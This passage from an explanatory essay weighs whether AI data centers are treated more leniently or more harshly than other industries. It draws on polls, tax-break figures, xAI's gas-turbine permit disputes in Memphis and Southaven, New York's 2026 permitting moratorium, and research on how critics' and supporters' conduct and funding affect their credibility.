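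Milltown found that only 8 percent of opponents know of a data center near their home. Axios takes this as a sign that data centers symbolize wider anger about AI. The figure would be more informative if compared with the same figure for supporters, since few Americans of any opinion may know of a data center nearby. People can also object to a planned data center before it is built.

Pollsters could better test for a double standard by describing the same building to everyone, such as one that draws 100 megawatts, uses 500,000 gallons of water a day and employs 80 people. They would tell a random half of respondents that it trains AI models and the other half that it makes car parts. Any gap in support would then come from the building's purpose. No pollster seems to have done this. Public First's banking question comes closest, but people may assume, usually correctly, that a data center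 for AI uses more power than one for a bank.

The polls therefore support the claim that Americans now judge data centers more harshly than almost anything else a developer might build nearby, partly because of AI's reputation. They don't show that this is unfair. A resident who would also refuse a car plant that used as much power and water and created as few jobs is applying the same standard to both, and one who says AI isn't worth the resources has given a reason for treating data centers differently.

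### Tax breaks and faster permits

Many governments have treated data centers more generously than the public would. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites figures from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, showing that at least ten states each lose over $100 million a year in tax revenue to data centers. Texas lost more than $1 billion in 2025. The few states that have calculated the return on their sales tax exemptions lose 52 to 70 cents of every dollar they exempt.

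A sales tax exemption for data centers isn't necessarily special treatment, since most states also exempt factory machinery, and servers are a data center's machinery. But data centers bring fewer jobs for the money. AI Now Institute puts the average cost of their tax breaks at almost $2 million per job. When Georgia offered the carmaker Rivian incentives worth about $1.5 billion in 2022, the company promised 7,500 jobs, which is about $200,000 per job, or a tenth as much. A state might also want the property taxes a data center pays, but then it should judge the deal by the revenue left after the tax breaks.

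Governments have offered faster permits too. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and the power equipment that serves them. The federal government has also opened some of its own land to data centers. Food & Water Watch's *What the AI Data Center Boom Means For Our Water and Climate* (2025) reports that Pennsylvania politicians of both parties were backing bills to fast-track data centers and energy projects. A steel mill could also benefit from faster permits for power lines, but it could not use a program open only to data centers.

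### xAI's gas turbines

Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest case of lenient treatment. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company normally needs a permit before installing large gas turbines. If the plant is a major source of pollution, regulators also decide what controls it must have.

xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), a statement by lawyers opposing the company, says that xAI installed 35 turbines there without a permit. Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*, reports that as many as 35 ran for months without pollution controls. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15.

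The county had a legal reason for allowing the others. According to the Memphis Flyer, the county's lawyers told an appeal hearing that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had said temporary turbines didn't need a permit. The opponents lost that appeal. About a month later, in January 2026, the EPA announced that large gas turbines need a permit even if they are temporary. Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*, says the rule could make it harder for xAI to expand quickly. A letter on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's website quotes the EPA as saying it had historically regulated even portable turbines "as stationary sources".

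The dispute recurred across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a gas plant for its second data center, Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator said the turbines needed no permit because they were "mobile" and would stay for less than a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 over 27 turbines. That month it also helped appeal a state permit that allows xAI to run 41. The NAACP alleges in court filings that the plant had 57 by June, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit* (2026).

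The US Justice Department then took xAI's side, citing national security. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) quotes a statement that a government version of xAI's Grok "provides critical support" for the military. In October the judge rejected the department's attempt to stop the case, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group involved in the suit. Ten days later she refused xAI's request to dismiss it. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's rules. She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

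It is hard to know whether regulators would have let a steel or car plant do the same. On the EPA's reading, the permit requirement applies regardless of who owns the turbines, so a steelmaker that wanted 35 of them would have needed permits first. Regulators therefore treated xAI more leniently than that reading allows. But Mississippi used an exemption for mobile equipment, not for AI, and a steelmaker might have received it too. To show favoritism, critics would need a case in which the same regulator refused another company.

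The Justice Department's intervention is better evidence because its argument depended on what the turbines were for. A tank armor plant could claim to be just as important to the military, but a maker of family cars could not. In this case, the federal government treated an AI company's purpose as a reason for leniency, but the court so far has not.

### Moratorium campaigns and new state laws

Critics have asked governments to treat data centers more strictly than other industries, at least for a time. In December 2025, more than 230 groups asked Congress for a national moratorium. Undark quotes their warning that AI and data centers were "threatening Americans’ economic, environmental, climate and water security".

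Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later introduced a national moratorium bill that addresses much more than environmental harm. Bernard (2026) explains in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that the freeze would end only after the country adopted comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections. Even a data center that used no water and ran entirely on new wind power would have to wait. Nobody would attach those conditions to a car plant, but the bill's sponsors openly cite AI's effect on society as the reason.

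State bills rarely mention AI's effects at all. Bernard, who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group, found that their direction has changed quickly:

| Data center bills in Congress and the states | Earlier years, to mid-2025 | 2026 legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Bills reviewed | 308 | 473 |
| Bills that introduce or increase incentives | 98 (32%) | 54 (11%) |

By the end of July 2026, the 2026 legislatures had enacted 47 of these measures, all at the state level. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine reduced existing incentives, and twelve called for studies or data. Only two increased incentives, and both dated from April 2025.

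Some of the rules single out data centers more than others do. Some bills would require developers to set aside money to restore a site if they abandon it, as many states already require for wind and solar farms. Others would restrict nondisclosure agreements between developers and officials. Companies of all kinds use such agreements when they negotiate with local governments, so a rule for data centers alone is harder to justify than one that covers every developer. Rules that require reporting of water and electricity use raise the same issue, though the industry's record of secrecy is a reason to start with data centers.

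### New York's pause

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the state will not issue discretionary environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more until officials finish studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. Applications the state had already accepted as complete can go ahead, as can projects that need only local permits.

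The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, the exemption covers Empire AI, a research consortium. The table shows how the order would apply to five hypothetical projects that each draw 60 megawatts and need a state environmental permit.

| Project drawing 60 megawatts | Effect of the order |
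|---|---|
| Commercial AI data center | Paused |
| Data center for online banking | Paused |
| Data center for the Empire AI consortium | Exempt |
| Data center used mainly for manufacturing | Exempt |
| Steel mill or car plant | Not covered |

The order favors purposes that the state considers valuable. It doesn't sort projects by footprint alone, since all five would put the same load on the grid. It also doesn't single out AI, since it pauses the bank's data center and lets the research consortium build. Public First's poll suggests that the public makes a different distinction and views a data center for banking more favorably than one for AI.

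The order's stated reason is that ordinary New Yorkers shouldn't pay for grid upgrades that serve large users. That reason applies equally to a steel mill. The state can answer that data centers are causing the problem. They had asked for nearly 12 gigawatts of connections by May 2026, about as much as 200 steel mills of 60 megawatts each would need. A government can reasonably start with the fastest-growing industry, especially if the pause is short. There is less reason for a permanent rule to treat data centers and steel mills differently. New York could require every new customer above 50 megawatts to pay for its own upgrades, which would protect households just as well and give supporters of AI little reason to object.

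The state legislature wants stricter rules. In June it passed a bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* adds that the bill would set separate electricity and water rates and renewable energy targets for large data centers. Hodgson Russ expected Hochul to veto it by the end of the year. On December 2, Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reported that the bill was on its way to her desk.

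Statewide freezes on new data centers are still rare. Maine's legislature passed one in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. In *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, Data Center Watch (2026) counts 14 states where lawmakers have introduced restrictions, and says that cities and towns have enacted most of the rules now in force. Local opposition can be just as effective. Grist reports that at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, stalled or failed in the first three months of 2026.

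New York has also singled out an industry before. In 2014 it banned fracking, a method of extracting gas by forcing water into rock, after a campaign over water, noise and air pollution. Food & Water Watch campaigned for both that ban and the data center moratorium, so it can't fairly be accused of raising these concerns only when AI came along.

Overall, the law doesn't favor either side. The federal government and some local regulators have been more lenient with AI companies than the usual rules for factories would suggest, and for years states subsidized data centers at a very high cost per job. New York and many towns now impose restrictions on data centers that wouldn't apply to a steel mill with the same demand for power. AI companies and their opponents can each find real examples of unfair treatment, often from different levels of government.

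### Whether a critic's conduct affects trust

In public debate, critics and supporters face different kinds of suspicion. People accuse critics of hypocrisy if they fly, eat beef or use AI, and they accuse supporters of taking money from the industry. Both accusations can affect whether people believe the figures each side cites.

In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber measured the effect of apparent hypocrisy. In two large online surveys, they randomly assigned people to read one of 18 descriptions of a climate researcher's personal carbon footprint. The researcher advised people to fly less, save energy at home or take public transportation. Participants found a researcher with a large footprint much less credible than one with a small footprint, and they reported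 weaker intentions to follow the advice. The effect was large whether or not participants thought climate change was important.

In a 2019 follow-up, Attari, Krantz and Weber found that a communicator's large footprint also reduced support for the climate policies they recommended. This effect was much smaller if the communicator had since cut their emissions.

These results suggest that critics of AI would lose credibility if people saw them using it heavily. They apply most closely to a campaigner who tells others to give up chatbots and then uses one to write speeches. They are less relevant to a hydrologist who tells a town council how much water its pipes can carry, because the hydrologist isn't asking anyone to live differently. The experiments also tested large personal footprints, while ordinary chatbot use has a tiny one. A critic might still lose credibility over such a small inconsistency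 because it is so easy to see, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

Supporters mostly avoid this penalty. Masley can use ChatGPT every day without contradicting himself, because he says it is harmless. AI companies face the penalty only if they have made promises about the climate, as the largest ones have.

### Suspicions about money

Supporters face questions about money instead. Some people suspect that the industry pays Masley, and he keeps what Undark calls an "exhaustive disclaimer" on his website denying it. The AI Infrastructure Coalition has approvingly shared one of his posts about AI and energy prices, and Anthropic has cited his work. This shows that his arguments are useful to the industry, but nobody has published evidence that it pays him for them.

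The coalition differs because its purpose is to promote AI construction. One of its leaders, former senator Kyrsten Sinema, helped write the opinion article that compared data centers' water use with that of golf courses. She was also advocating for a data center project in Arizona that local people opposed, partly because of its water use. Readers of the article had good reason to want to know about her advocacy. It makes checking what the comparison leaves out more important, though it doesn't make the comparison false.

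Critics have interests of their own. Residents may worry about the value of their homes, and advocacy groups need donations. Food & Water Watch asks for money on the same page as its case against data centers. The group also writes there that AI could use "around 300 terawatts of energy annually" by 2028. It presumably means terawatt-hours, a mistake that a reader can spot without knowing who funds the group.

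Some supporters go further and suspect foreign involvement. The investor Paul Graham argued that a well-organized Chinese government would be funding opposition to American data centers, and so presumably already is. This argument is no better than the suspicion about Masley, since both infer a payment from who benefits.

Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim. Anyone could divide the water figure for Cerrillos by its population, so Masley's correction would have been just as valid if Google had paid for it. Almost nobody outside OpenAI can check Altman's figure for the energy a query uses, so his interest in a low number is a good reason for caution. The same caution applies to a campaign group that cites a private estimate without publishing its method.

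Evidence on credibility shows that people who ask others to use less energy lose trust when they use a lot themselves. Most supporters of AI never make that request, but people suspect them of being paid for their views, a suspicion that seldom falls on a resident who objects to a data center at a town meeting. To compare how people judge the two sides, researchers could show them the same correct figure for a data center's water use and vary only the speaker: a critic who uses AI, a critic who doesn't, an unpaid supporter and a supporter who works for the industry. Without a study like that, neither side can show that people judge it more harshly than the other.
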